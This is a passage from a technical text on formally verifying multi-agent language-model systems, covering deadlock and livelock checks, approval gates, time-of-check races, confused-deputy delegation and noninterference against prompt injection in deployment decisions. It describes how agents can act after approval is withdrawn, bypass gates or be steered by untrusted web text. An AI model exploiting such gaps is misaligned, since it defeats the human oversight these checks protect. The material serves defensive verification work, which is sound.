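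*n*(*t₁*) < *n*(*t₂*) < … < *n*(*tₖ*) < *n*(*t₁*),

where *n*(*t*) is the number of tool *t*. No number is less than itself, so there is no such circle.

This proof covers more cases than the seven-state search, which covered two agents and two tools, but its assumptions are easy to break. An agent that holds D and discovers that it needs R has to return D and start again. An agent that stops while holding R blocks the other agents even though there is no circular wait. The rule also has to cover every kind of lock, including shared read locks.

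In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the locking scheme that databases use, and found that shared read locks were the main problem. An agent took a shared lock on anything it read and an exclusive lock on anything it wrote, and held every lock until it finished. Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five tasks on a live computing cluster, paired each with a second task designed to conflict with it, and ran each pair ten times. The agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per run. That rate is a poor guide to everyday work because the pairs were designed to conflict, but the mechanism is likely to be common. Agents read widely before they act, so each soon holds read locks on things the other needs to change.

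Numbering the objects would not prevent all of these deadlocks. If two agents hold read locks on the same file and both try to write to it, each waits for the other to release its lock. The proof does not apply because neither agent is requesting a higher-numbered object. To avoid this deadlock, an agent that may need to write has to take the exclusive lock from the start.

When two agents deadlocked, Lyu and colleagues' software chose one as the victim, reversed its writes, cleared its context and restarted it. This recovery was possible only because each tool had saved what it needed to reverse its own writes. In one run, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds and the victim lost all its work. The pair took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when one agent ran after the other. Across all ten pairs, running the agents with locking was only 1.04 times as fast as running them in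 sequence.

### A deadlock without locks

Agents can also deadlock when they share no tools at all. Suppose a coordinator expects one report from each of two workers and finishes after two reports. A worker whose next tool call fails has to redo its job and report again:

```
datatype Worker = w1 | w2
channel report, ack : Worker

Coord(0) = SKIP
Coord(n) = report?w -> ack.w -> Coord(n-1)

Work(w) = report.w -> ack.w -> (SKIP |~| Work(w))

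Team = (Work(w1) ||| Work(w2)) [| {| report, ack |} |] Coord(2)
```

The internal choice `|~|` stands for the tool call, which may succeed or fail regardless of what the coordinator is ready for. If both calls succeed, both workers and the coordinator terminate. But if the second worker's call fails after the trace ⟨report.w1, ack.w1, report.w2, ack.w2⟩, that worker offers a third report when the coordinator has already finished. The second worker then never terminates, although the first can.

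None of the remedies for locks would help. The worker is waiting for the coordinator, but the coordinator is waiting for nobody, so there is no circular wait. The search still finds the fault because it looks for any state without a next step, whatever the reason. The coordinator should count the workers that have declared themselves finished instead of counting reports.

In a larger system, the same mistake can be very hard to spot. Xia and colleagues describe a protocol for seven agents writing a survey paper, in which a data analyst finishes after serving each researcher once. In TLC's 97-step counterexample, a reviewer then asks one researcher for a revision, and the researcher requests new data from the analyst, which has already finished. The researcher waits for the data, the reviewer waits for the researcher, and the editor waits for the reviewer. To find this deadlock by reading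 the four routines involved, a person would have had to think of a late revision and notice that the analyst would no longer be running.

### When some agents can still move

Suppose a third agent, C, edits documentation and uses neither R nor D. A and B can still block each other, but C can keep working, so every state of the system has a next step. The deadlock check therefore passes, even though Coffman and colleagues would call A and B deadlocked.

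The modeller can catch this directly by adding the safety property that no group of agents is ever waiting in a circle, which the search then tests in every state. Coffman and colleagues show that when there is only one of each resource, such a circle always means deadlock. With several interchangeable copies, such as three identical build servers, it may not, because an agent outside the circle can return a copy that frees an agent inside it.

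The earlier lock that returns `busy` allows a livelock if A and B hold their first tool while they repeat their requests. Releasing that tool before retrying is better, because the agents' timing will probably diverge eventually. But the model doesn't guarantee this, so a checker will report the loop in which both agents always take their first tool, fail to get the second, and release the first at the same time.

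Livelock can also occur without locks. Lyu and colleagues give the example of one agent told to set *x* to half of *y*, and another told to set *y* to half of *x*. Each agent corrects its own result when it learns of the other's write, which makes the other's result out of date. They never stop, although either could easily have finished if it had gone first. Lyu and colleagues solve this by ranking the agents at the start and sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones, which applies the idea of numbering tools to agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) treats a related failure, oscillation, as a separate category. Oscillation is a repeating pattern that blocks progress, so in an LTS it is a loop like any other livelock.

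Starvation means one agent waits forever while others get their work done. It can happen in the seven-state design that passed the deadlock check. A takes R, finishes its routine, returns R and immediately takes it again, and keeps doing this, so B never gets a turn.

Whether a checker reports that B may never get R depends on the modeller's fairness assumption. Under weak fairness, a step that stays possible without interruption must eventually happen. B's step becomes impossible each time A takes R, so weak fairness does not guarantee that B ever gets R. Under strong fairness, a step that becomes possible again and again must eventually happen, so B does get R. The modeller should assume strong fairness only if the real lock provides something like it, for example by serving requests in the order they arrive.

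Another approach is to limit the number of retries. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for agents that change shared state and retry after a conflict, allows five attempts by default. If each attempt fails independently with probability *c*, an agent succeeds within *K* attempts with probability 1 − *c*ᴷ. With 16 agents working on the same piece of state, *c* was 0.856. At that rate, five attempts give about a 54% chance of success (*S-Bus* gives 47%, which does not match its formula), and a 95% chance takes about 20 attempts. Conflicts among real agents tend to come in bursts, so *S-Bus* recommends at least doubling the number of attempts in that case. A limit ends the waiting, but an agent that reaches it has not completed its task.

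| Fault | What the agents do | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock of the whole system | Nobody can take a step, and somebody has not finished | Search for states without a next step |
| Deadlock of some agents | They block one another while others continue | Safety property that forbids circular waiting, or a liveness property for each agent |
| Livelock | They act forever without completing any work | Liveness property such as "some agent eventually completes a job" |
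| Starvation | One waits forever while others complete work | Liveness property for each agent, with a stated fairness assumption |

A safety property that checks only for circular waiting would miss agents that are stuck for other reasons, such as a worker whose coordinator has left. The liveness property would catch both kinds of problem.

TLC checks liveness in a separate procedure, which runs only if the user has configured liveness properties, according to TLA+'s *Codebase Architecture Walkthrough*. FDR looks for livelock by checking for divergence, an endless run of silent steps, and the University of Oxford lists separate assertions for deadlock and divergence. To check A and B for divergence, the modeller hides the requests, refusals and returns, and leaves one visible event for each completed job. An endless retry then appears as a divergence, but starvation does not, because the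 other agent's completed jobs are visible events that break up the run of silent steps.

A team may have good reason to skip liveness checks. Xia and colleagues verify no liveness properties because many protocols normally let a reviewer reject a draft any number of times, and requiring guaranteed termination would rule that out. A protocol can therefore pass their checker and still have livelock or starvation.

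### Can agents talk their way out?

Language-model agents, unlike ordinary programs, can discuss the problem. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested how much this helps, using Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem from the 1960s. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat.

In the main experiment, the five agents at the table were copies of the same model. At each step, all five simultaneously chose whether to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what they held, or wait. Each agent knew only its own situation and the state of its two forks. An agent that got both forks ate and returned them automatically. Each run lasted at most 30 steps.

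The instructions named the problem and told the agents to avoid deadlock, "where everyone holds one fork and waits forever", but four of the five models deadlocked in more than half of their runs. The deadlock rate was lowest for GPT-5.2, at 25.0% (20 runs, 95% interval 11.2 to 46.9%), and highest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 90.0% (30 runs, 74.4 to 96.5%). Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 55.0% of runs, Grok 4.1 in 70.0% and Llama 4 Maverick in 76.7%. Agents that picked their actions at random deadlocked in 13.3% of 30 runs (5.3 to 29.7%), so no model did measurably better than chance. These models are from 2025, and later ones may do better.

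"Deadlock" has a looser meaning in these figures than in model checking. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count a run as deadlocked once every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though any agent could still release its fork. They also count runs that reach the time limit before every agent has eaten enough. This explains why Claude Opus 4.5 did no better when the agents took turns (60.0%). Those runs timed out, with the agents spending about 36% of their actions waiting.

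Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had failed most often:

| Condition | Runs | Deadlock rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7% |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1% |
| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% |
| No discussion, memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% | 64.0–94.8% |
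| No discussion, told to predict the neighbours' actions | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% |
| No discussion, told which fork to take first | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0–16.1% |
| No discussion, ten agents | 30 | 10.0% | 3.5–25.6% |

One round of messages made no detectable difference. For Llama 4 Maverick, the deadlock rate was higher with one round than with no messages (93.3% against 76.7%), although the intervals overlap. A likely reason is that all five agents announce their plans at once, so an agent that learns of a clash has no chance to propose a different plan and see whether the others accept it, as it does with three rounds.

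Three rounds helped this model, but twenty runs without a deadlock are consistent with a true deadlock rate of up to 16.1%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 380 such runs. With three rounds, the agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. If each of the five decides independently, all of them follow the plan in only about a quarter of the steps. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried three rounds only with Gemini, so there is no evidence that this would work for the other four models.

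The fixed order is more efficient than three rounds of discussion, which needed four to five times as many model calls. The order added only one paragraph to the prompt, telling even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left. If fork *i* lies to the right of philosopher *i*, counting from zero, this is the same as listing the forks in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3 and always taking the earlier one first. The proof above therefore shows that agents who follow the rule can never wait in a circle. The twenty runs were needed only to find out whether Gemini would follow the rule.

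Discussion is also less useful to A and B than it was to the philosophers. Hasan and BusiReddyGari had the agents talk before they committed. Once A has R and B has D, talking can help only if one of them can return its tool before finishing its job. If they run in separate applications, they may have no way to talk, since MCP provides no channel between two clients of the same server. In the model, a discussion adds steps before either agent takes a tool, but each agent still makes its own choice afterwards, so a checker would find the same deadlock a few steps later.

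## Checking that no agent acts without permission

Whether B may deploy depends on what happened earlier, unlike whether A and B are deadlocked. The modeller therefore writes the rule as a second process that can perform every permitted sequence of events and no others. The checker then compares the system with that process.

### The rule as a process

B may deploy only after a person has approved, only once per approval, and never after the person has withdrawn the approval. In CSP, this takes two states:

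```
No   = approve -> Yes [] withdraw -> No
Yes  = approve -> Yes [] withdraw -> No [] deploy -> No
Spec = No
```

`No` does not offer `deploy`. Both states offer `approve` and `withdraw` because the person can do either at any time. If `No` lacked `withdraw`, the checker would report a violation whenever the person withdrew an approval twice. Two approvals in a row still allow only one deployment, because the second changes nothing.

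The event `deploy` has to mean that the new version goes live, not that B asks for it, because a request that the server refuses does no harm.

A system P refines `Spec` in its traces, written Spec ⊑_T P, if

traces(P) ⊆ traces(Spec).

In FDR, the check is `assert Spec [T= System \ Others`, where `Others` contains every event except the three in the rule. If those other events were not hidden, the first `take` would count as a violation, because `Spec` never offers it.

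A system that does nothing passes this check because its only trace is the empty one. The liveness property that B carries out approved deployments therefore needs a separate check.

"Once per approval" may also be the wrong rule. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that several tool calls can carry out one decision the user approved. If a release consists of a database migration, an installation and a traffic switch, the specification should allow all three calls before it returns to `No`.

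### Running the system and the rule side by side

The checker explores pairs of states, one from the system and one from `Spec`. When the system takes a silent step, `Spec` stays in the same state. When the system performs a visible event, `Spec` has to perform the same event, and the search continues from the new pair. If `Spec` cannot perform the event, the checker stops and returns the trace that led there.

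This works because `Spec` has only one possible next state for each event. If a specification allows several next states for the same event, the checker first converts it into an equivalent process that allows only one. The conversion can make the specification exponentially larger, but permission rules tend to be small. The number of pairs is then at most the number of system states times the number of states in the converted specification.

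### The withdrawal that comes too late

The earlier model of the approval combines the check and the deployment into one event. It passes this test only because it offers `deploy` exactly when `Spec` does, so the property the team wanted to prove is already built into the model.

In practice, B asks whether the approval stands, gets a reply, and acts on it:

```
channel approve, withdraw, ask, deploy
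channel reply : Bool

Off = approve -> On [] withdraw -> Off [] reply!false -> Off [] deploy -> Off
On  = approve -> On [] withdraw -> Off [] reply!true  -> On  [] deploy -> Off

B = ask -> reply?ok -> if ok then deploy -> B else B

System = Off [| {| reply, deploy |} |] B
assert Spec [T= System \ {| ask, reply |}
```

There are six reachable pairs, and one of them breaks the rule:

| Event | Approval record | B | `Spec` |
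|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | `Off` | idle | `No` |
| `approve` | `On` | idle | `Yes` |
| `ask`, hidden | `On` | waiting for the reply | `Yes` |
| `reply.true`, hidden | `On` | about to deploy | `Yes` |
| `withdraw` | `Off` | about to deploy | `No` |
| `deploy` | | | does not offer it |

The counterexample is ⟨approve, withdraw, deploy⟩. If two copies of B run at once, the same gap lets both get the reply `true` before either deploys, so one approval permits two deployments.

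The model needs the branch `deploy -> Off` in the state `Off`, even though it looks like a mistake. Without that branch, the record would block any late deployment by not offering the shared event, which a database row cannot do. The check would then pass, and the modeller would have hidden the race without merging any events.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found the same underlying fault in several separate lines of work: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". One example is a since-patched flaw in Claude Code that allowed versions before 1.0.111 to run a project's code before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust the project.

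Making the agent more careful helps only a little. *Mind the Gap* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 66 tasks for these races and tested three defences: rewriting prompts, monitoring the state, and fusing separate tools into one. According to Rashidi, the three together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

An agent can also exceed an approval without a race, and races may not be the most common cause. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories about products that went beyond what somebody had approved. In five, the approval remained in force after a later change, for example to a script or a configuration entry. In the other twelve, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did more than the approval named or displayed. To catch cases like these twelve, the specification has to define what each approval covers, with events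 such as `approve.v` and `deploy.v` for version `v`.

### A gate that checks at the moment of effect

The repair is to move the check out of B and into a gate in front of D:

```
Off  = approve -> On [] withdraw -> Off [] refuse -> Off
On   = approve -> On [] withdraw -> Off [] deploy -> Off
Gate = request -> (deploy -> Gate [] refuse -> Gate)

System = Off [| {| deploy, refuse |} |] Gate
```

This model passes, even though `deploy` is again a single event that checks the approval and uses it. That was inaccurate for the first system but is accurate here if the real gate does both in one indivisible step. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) makes the same point about data that changes while an agent works: a comparison made before the write can miss a change that happens between the two.

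A database can check an approval and mark it as used in one transaction, but that transaction cannot include an installation on live servers. The gate therefore has to mark the approval as used before installing. Anyone who withdraws approval during the installation is too late and should see a message saying so. Calls already under way when a permission ends need a similar decision. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) requires the system either to place such a call in a definite order before it takes effect or to check it again when it does.

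Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose single-use permits, which the gate rechecks and consumes at the moment of effect. Their proofs assume complete mediation, meaning that every protected effect passes through the gate. A command line with direct access to the live servers would break this assumption. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a defence against changed arguments. The gate computes a digest of the parameters it is about to execute and refuses the call if the digest differs from the one in the authorisation.

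An expiry time is a weak substitute for this check. A token can outlive its task, and it still works after permission is withdrawn. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an analysis by Parakhin in which the number of unauthorised calls grows with the agent's call rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. At two calls a second, a five-minute token would allow up to 600 calls after the withdrawal. Limiting the number of calls instead bounds the damage regardless of the agent's speed.

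The gate also needs to keep a history of requests, because a second deployment request can look exactly like the first. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, tested this with 500 financial requests, each valid by itself. A gate that judged each request separately approved all 500, while one that used the same scoring but kept a history let only two through without further review. Fernandez was testing his own product, but no rule about single requests could have told the 500 apart.

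### Who holds the key

A gate is useful only if nobody can go around it. In CCS, restriction expresses this:

```
Team = A | B | ((Gate | D) \ {install})
```

D installs a version when it performs `install?`. Restriction prevents processes outside the bracket from communicating with those inside on `install`, so only `Gate` can trigger D's installation. This holds whatever A and B do, which matters when each contains a language model whose behavior nobody can predict. The name `install` acts as a credential. If somebody pastes the deployment key into B's configuration, an accurate model must place B inside the bracket, where it can trigger an installation without asking.

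CCS fixes who has each name when the modeller writes the model. The π-calculus, which *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) treats as CCS with channel names as messages, lets a process hand over a credential while the system runs. But no operation makes the recipient forget a name. To lend access and later end it, the owner sends the name of a forwarder instead:

```
F = lend?.install!.F + withdraw?.0
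```

F accepts a withdrawal only between calls, so no installation follows a completed withdrawal.

When an agent delegates, it should be able to pass on only authority that it has. If auth(*i*) is the set of calls that agent *i* may make, the rule allows *i* to grant a set *X* only if *X* ⊆ auth(*i*). Along a chain of agents with no other source of authority, each set is then contained in the one before, so the last agent can do nothing that the first could not. Withdrawal has to travel down the same chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "orphaned instances", delegates that keep running after somebody has terminated their supervisor. (If agents can also create new agents and new rights without limit, no algorithm can decide in general who might gain which right, as Zhu and Wang note.)

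The subset rule doesn't protect the system when the delegate has authority of its own. Suppose A lacks permission to deploy but asks B to do it, and B, which has permission, complies. Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a system directory, and a user made it overwrite the billing file there by naming that file as the output destination.

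*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that accesses a target it is permitted to access but the user is not. Formally, (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R, where R is the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. For example, an agent acts as a confused deputy if it opens a salary database for an employee who is not allowed to open it.

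Permission safety as defined so far does not prevent an agent from asking an authorised agent to do something the first agent may not do, because it checks only the permission of the agent that acts. The specification needs events that name both agents, such as `deploy.b.a` for a deployment by B at A's request, and must allow each event only if both have permission. This rule is too strict for services meant to do what their callers cannot, such as one that reports average salaries to staff who may not see individual salaries. For these services, the modeller has to list what each service may do for which callers.

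The running system also has to carry the originator's identity in a form that A cannot forge. B's language model cannot supply it, since A could tell B that the person wants the deployment. Agent frameworks offer little help. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a default runtime with an attacker controlling the model, and the runtime failed against all four delegation threats the paper considered. Of the four popular frameworks the paper examined, three had no confinement and one had partial confinement. Researchers have also found delegation flaws in A2A.

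### A framework for MCP whose states carry permissions

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, put permissions into the transition system itself. Each state has three parts: the active connections, the information available to each agent, and the capabilities that agents have been granted. A capability is a tuple

*c* = (*t*, *params*, *scope*, *ttl*, *σ_c*),

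which names a tool, the arguments it allows, a kind of operation (read, write or execute), a lifetime, and a signature from the issuer. Before each call, the gate verifies that the agent has a valid capability for the tool, that the arguments and the operation fall within it, and that it has not expired.

These four checks would not enforce the rule for B. The tuple has no field for a withdrawal or a number of uses, so B could deploy repeatedly until the capability expired, even after the person had changed their mind.

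The transition system has similar gaps. Its labels cover discovery, tool calls, reading, sampling and session management, but not granting or withdrawing permissions. A whole tool call is one transition, so nothing can happen between the check and the effect, and the race cannot appear. To check B's deployments, a modeller would have to add `approve` and `withdraw` and split the call, as Schlapbach's semantics does.

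Acharya and Gupta define four security properties, and the support for them varies:

| Property | Meaning | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | A tool's definition at each call is the one the user approved | Short proof that comparing hashes decides this |
| Data confinement | No data flows to a less trusted domain without authorisation | Stated as decidable, with a one-sentence sketch |
| Privilege boundedness | An agent's effective permissions stay within its capabilities and those of its active tools | Definition only |
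| Context isolation | What an agent learns from one server does not affect its calls to another without authorisation | Definition only |

The proof for tool integrity shows how to monitor a given run, but not that every run of a system is safe. It also covers only a tool's definition, and Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that a server can change the code behind a tool without changing its description.

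The claim about data confinement requires finitely many domains and security levels. The proposed construction needs a finite transition system, which this condition does not guarantee because the information available to an agent can grow without limit.

An agent with permission for both tools can read a private file and then send an email without violating privilege boundedness, even though the property is meant to prevent agents from combining harmless tools for a harmful purpose. A separate policy in the framework comes closer to addressing the problem by allowing or denying pairs of tools used in sequence.

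The 91% threat coverage claimed for the framework means that its design addresses 21 of the 23 attacks on a list that Acharya and Gupta compiled. Nobody has implemented the framework or tried those attacks against it.

### Stale reads, vanished tools and reordered effects

An approval is only one kind of shared data that can change while an agent works. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models each agent operation as a read, a generation phase that can last minutes, and a write. Khan defines four faults in TLA+:

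- Stale generation: an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and drafts a booking. The user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the old date.
- Phantom tool: an agent plans to use a tool that disappears from the registry before the call.
- Causal cascade: an agent builds on another agent's result, the system retracts that result, and the work based on it stays in place.
- Tool-effect reordering: an agent issues calls in one order, and they take effect in another.

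Stale generation occurs when operation *i* reads a cell, another agent's operation *j* writes a different value to it, and

read(*i*) < write(*j*) < write(*i*).

If the cell is the approval, *j* the withdrawal and *i* the deployment, this is the race above.

The TLC model checker found an example of each fault with at most two agents, two cells and four operations. The same faults can occur in any larger system, because the extra agents can stay idle. However, finding no fault in a small search does not rule one out in a larger system.

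Khan then used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to discharge 274 proof obligations. The detectors for stale generation, phantom tools and reordering provably flag exactly the recorded histories that match their definitions, while the cascade detector flags a wider set. Khan also verified three ways of running agents against stale generation. Locking and a strict form of snapshot isolation exclude it without conditions. Under snapshot isolation, an agent works from a snapshot of the data and must start again if what it read has changed by the time it commits. The default form of snapshot isolation skips that check for operations that write nothing, so its guarantee holds only if every operation writes something. For the other three faults, the proofs cover separate models and small programs. All of these results depend on Khan's assumption that Rust's own locks work correctly.

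The model assumes that generation is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Real language models do not behave this way, but the proofs still hold because they concern recorded histories and allow any written values. The step from "the agent read an old value" to "the agent would have acted differently with the new one" does depend on determinism. Khan tested that step by giving agents the fresh value and comparing their decisions. In a controlled triage task, 150 of 200 decisions changed. In traces from the main experiments, the decision changed in all 43 cases for a reviewer, in 18 of 33 for an engineer, and in none of 100 for an editor whose writing did not depend on what it had read.

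This uncertainty doesn't matter for checking permission. If B deploys after the withdrawal, it breaks the rule even if it would have tried to deploy anyway.

Khan measured stale generation in 100 sessions for each combination of task and protection, using gpt-4o:

| | Edit and review | Plan and execute | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation, default form | 0% | 0% | 3% |

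Khan designed the first task to guarantee that the fault would occur, so the table shows how well the protections work, not how common the fault is. The remaining 3% came from an agent that read an old ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing anything, so there was no write to trigger the check. The check would also miss an agent that reads an approval and only tells another agent to go ahead.

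For the other faults, unprotected programs failed in all 1,000 artificial runs, and protected programs failed in none. Khan also tested cascades with live language models, and the protection worked in all 120 sessions in which a supervisor retracted a plan.

The reordering fault appeared in released software. ToolNode, a component of the agent framework LangGraph, starts all the calls from one turn at the same time. Khan gave three models a task whose five steps had to happen in order, with simulated delays. The models issued several calls together in 33 turns. In 24 of those turns the calls took effect in the wrong order, and in some the system sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The conversation history still listed the results in the right order, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the fault. When each call had to wait for the one before it, the fault did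 not occur in any of the 33 turns.

Protection added less overhead than Khan had expected. Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens in one task and no measurable extra tokens in most other comparisons. Locking raised token use in triage to 1.6 times the unprotected level with gpt-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had little effect on the other tasks. Khan attributes the main overhead figures to the strict form of snapshot isolation, but also reports that the pilot did not implement that form, so the figures probably belong to the default form. When many agents compete for the same data, each restart requires roughly one more generation.

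It is unclear how often deployed agents need this protection. Khan ran the detector on 600 published traces of multi-agent systems, half of the collection, and found no stale generation. However, few of those systems let agents read and write the same data, and Khan could not convert the other half of the traces.

### When one trace is not enough

Suppose the team instead wants to guarantee that untrusted text, such as a web page B reads, does not influence whether B deploys. A trace in which B reads a page and then deploys does not show whether this holds, because B might have deployed regardless of the page's content. The team has to compare that trace with one in which only the page's content differs. The classical form of this requirement is noninterference, which *AgentSecBench* (2026) describes as the question of whether variation in a protected input can affect an observable output.

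No specification process can express this through trace refinement. Take two agents that read a text `t`, which is either `plain` or `attack`, and then deploy or hold back:

```
P = read?t -> (deploy -> STOP |~| hold -> STOP)
Q = read?t -> if t == attack then deploy -> STOP else hold -> STOP
```

P can deploy or not after reading either text, so the text doesn't affect what P can do, and P satisfies the requirement. Q violates it because Q deploys only if it reads the attack. But every trace of Q is also a trace of P, so Q refines every specification that P refines. Any rule about single traces that accepts P must therefore also accept Q.

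Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called properties of whole sets of traces "hyperproperties". A checker can test many of them by running two copies of the formal model side by side with different secrets or texts and comparing the results. Language models add a difficulty because their unpredictable decisions are usually modeled as P. The formal model may then satisfy noninterference while the real agent behaves like Q.

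*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. For example, if an agent has permission to publish release notes, a permission check allows the call even if the notes contain a password.

Full noninterference would also rule out most useful agents, since people want an agent to act on what it reads. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent would not leak. This definition still compares runs, but the paper proves in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant that a simple rule about single traces is enough to guarantee it. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the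 system must revoke every tool that an attacker could exploit, and never give those tools back. For finite runs, the proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call and that the model obeys such instructions on a schedule fixed in advance.

For B, the rule is another small specification:

```
Clean   = deploy -> Clean [] readWeb -> Tainted
Tainted = readWeb -> Tainted
```

A checker can test this rule in the same way as the approval rule, but the rule prevents B from ever deploying again once it has read a web page, even a harmless one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a way to divide the work between two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, while the other reads that data and returns only values. An attacker can still use those values to choose the arguments of a call, such as the version to deploy, so the system also has to label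 them with their origin and refuse them where they could do harm.

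## Deciding whether one component can replace another

A team that has checked its agents for deadlocks and unpermitted actions will not want to repeat the whole search every time it changes a tool server. It would rather compare the new server with the old one and keep the earlier results if the two behave similarly enough. How similar they need to be depends on which differences the clients can notice.

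Suppose a server accepts one call and then replies `ok` or `fail`. In CCS there are two obvious ways to write it:

```
Late  = call?.(ok!.0 + fail!.0)
Early = call?.ok!.0 + call?.fail!.0
```

`Late` still offers both replies after it accepts the call, while `Early` commits to one reply when it accepts. They have the same traces: the empty trace, ⟨call⟩, ⟨call, ok⟩ and ⟨call, fail⟩. But they can behave differently with the client `call!.ok?.0`, which doesn't handle failure. If all three names are restricted so that no other process can take part, `Late` and the client synchronize on `ok` and finish. `Early` may offer only `fail!`, which the client never accepts, and then the two deadlock.

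Comparing traces is enough to preserve permission safety, but it would let the team swap `Late` for `Early`. Researchers verifying a retransmission protocol from Philips found that trace-based methods can overlook deadlocks (Groote and de Vink, 2026, *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2*).

`Early` is the more realistic model of a tool server, since a real server doesn't let its client pick whether a call succeeds.

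### Matching every step

Bisimulation compares states instead of traces. In Nestmann's definition, a relation ℬ between states is a strong bisimulation if, whenever p ℬ q:

- for every step p —α→ p′ there is a step q —α→ q′ with p′ ℬ q′, and
- for every step q —α→ q′ there is a step p —α→ p′ with p′ ℬ q′.

Two states p and q are strongly bisimilar, written p ~ q, if some strong bisimulation relates them. In a strong bisimulation, silent τ steps must be matched too.

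`Late` and `Early` fail this test after one step. When `Late` performs `call?`, it reaches a state that can send either reply. `Early` must match that step with one of its own `call?` transitions, each of which leads to a state that can send only one reply.

A relation that satisfies only the first condition is a simulation. `Late` simulates `Early`, but not vice versa. Even simulations in both directions are weaker than a bisimulation. For example, the reliable server `call?.ok!.0` always replies to a call, while the faulty server `call?.ok!.0 + call?.0` may accept a call and then stop without replying. The reliable server can match anything the faulty one does, and the faulty one can match the reliable one by always taking the branch that replies. But a bisimulation requires both states in each related pair to match each other's moves. If the faulty server accepts a call and stops, the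 reliable server can still send `ok!` after accepting the same call, and the faulty one cannot match it.

### Partition refinement, round by round

A checker does not have to guess the relation. It can start by assuming that all states are equivalent and separate them as it finds differences. To see this at work, add a third server, `Twin`, which forwards each call to one of two identical back ends. The three servers have these states:

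| State | Steps |
|---|---|
| L0 (`Late`) | call → L1 |
| L1 | ok → end; fail → end |
| E0 (`Early`) | call → E1; call → E2 |
| E1 | ok → end |
| E2 | fail → end |
| T0 (`Twin`) | call → T1; call → T2 |
| T1 and T2 | ok → end; fail → end |
| end | none |

In each round, two states stay in the same block only if, for every label, their steps lead to the same blocks of the previous round.

| Round | Blocks | Reason for the split |
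|---|---|---|
| 0 | {L0, L1, E0, E1, E2, T0, T1, T2, end} | |
| 1 | {L0, E0, T0}, {L1, T1, T2}, {E1}, {E2}, {end} | The states offer different actions |
| 2 | {L0, T0}, {E0}, {L1, T1, T2}, {E1}, {E2}, {end} | After `call`, E0 reaches {E1} and {E2}, while L0 and T0 reach {L1, T1, T2} |
| 3 | the same as in round 2 | No split, so the procedure stops |

L0 and T0 end in the same block, so `Late` and `Twin` are strongly bisimilar. `Twin` and `Early` both have two branches after a call, but only the branches of `Early` offer different next actions.

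The splits also yield a property that distinguishes the servers. In Hennessy–Milner logic, [a]φ means that φ holds after every *a* step, and ⟨a⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one. The formula [call]⟨ok⟩true therefore means that after every call, the server can reply `ok`. It is true of `Late` and `Twin` and false of `Early`. Strongly bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of this logic.

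The procedure stops when two successive partitions agree, which takes at most as many rounds as there are states, according to *Partition Refinement for Bisimilarity in CCP* (2012). Faster versions choose their splits carefully. The one in *An O(m log n) Algorithm for Stuttering Equivalence and Branching Bisimulation* (2016) runs in time proportional to *m* log *n* for *m* steps and *n* states, and *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) proves that no method of this kind can beat *n* log *n* in the worst case. The comparison therefore takes little computation relative to the size of the state space. According to Groote and de Vink, the largest state spaces that tools can now generate explicitly and reduce have around 10¹⁰ states.

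### Ignoring silent steps

Strong bisimilarity is too strict for most replacements. If the new server writes a log entry before it replies, its model might be `call?.τ.ok!.0` instead of `call?.ok!.0`. No client can detect the difference, but the two models are not strongly bisimilar because of the extra τ.

Weak bisimulation allows for this. Write q ⇒ q′ if q can reach q′ by zero or more silent steps. In a weak bisimulation, whenever p ℬ q:

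- if p —τ→ p′, then q ⇒ q′ for some q′ with p′ ℬ q′, and
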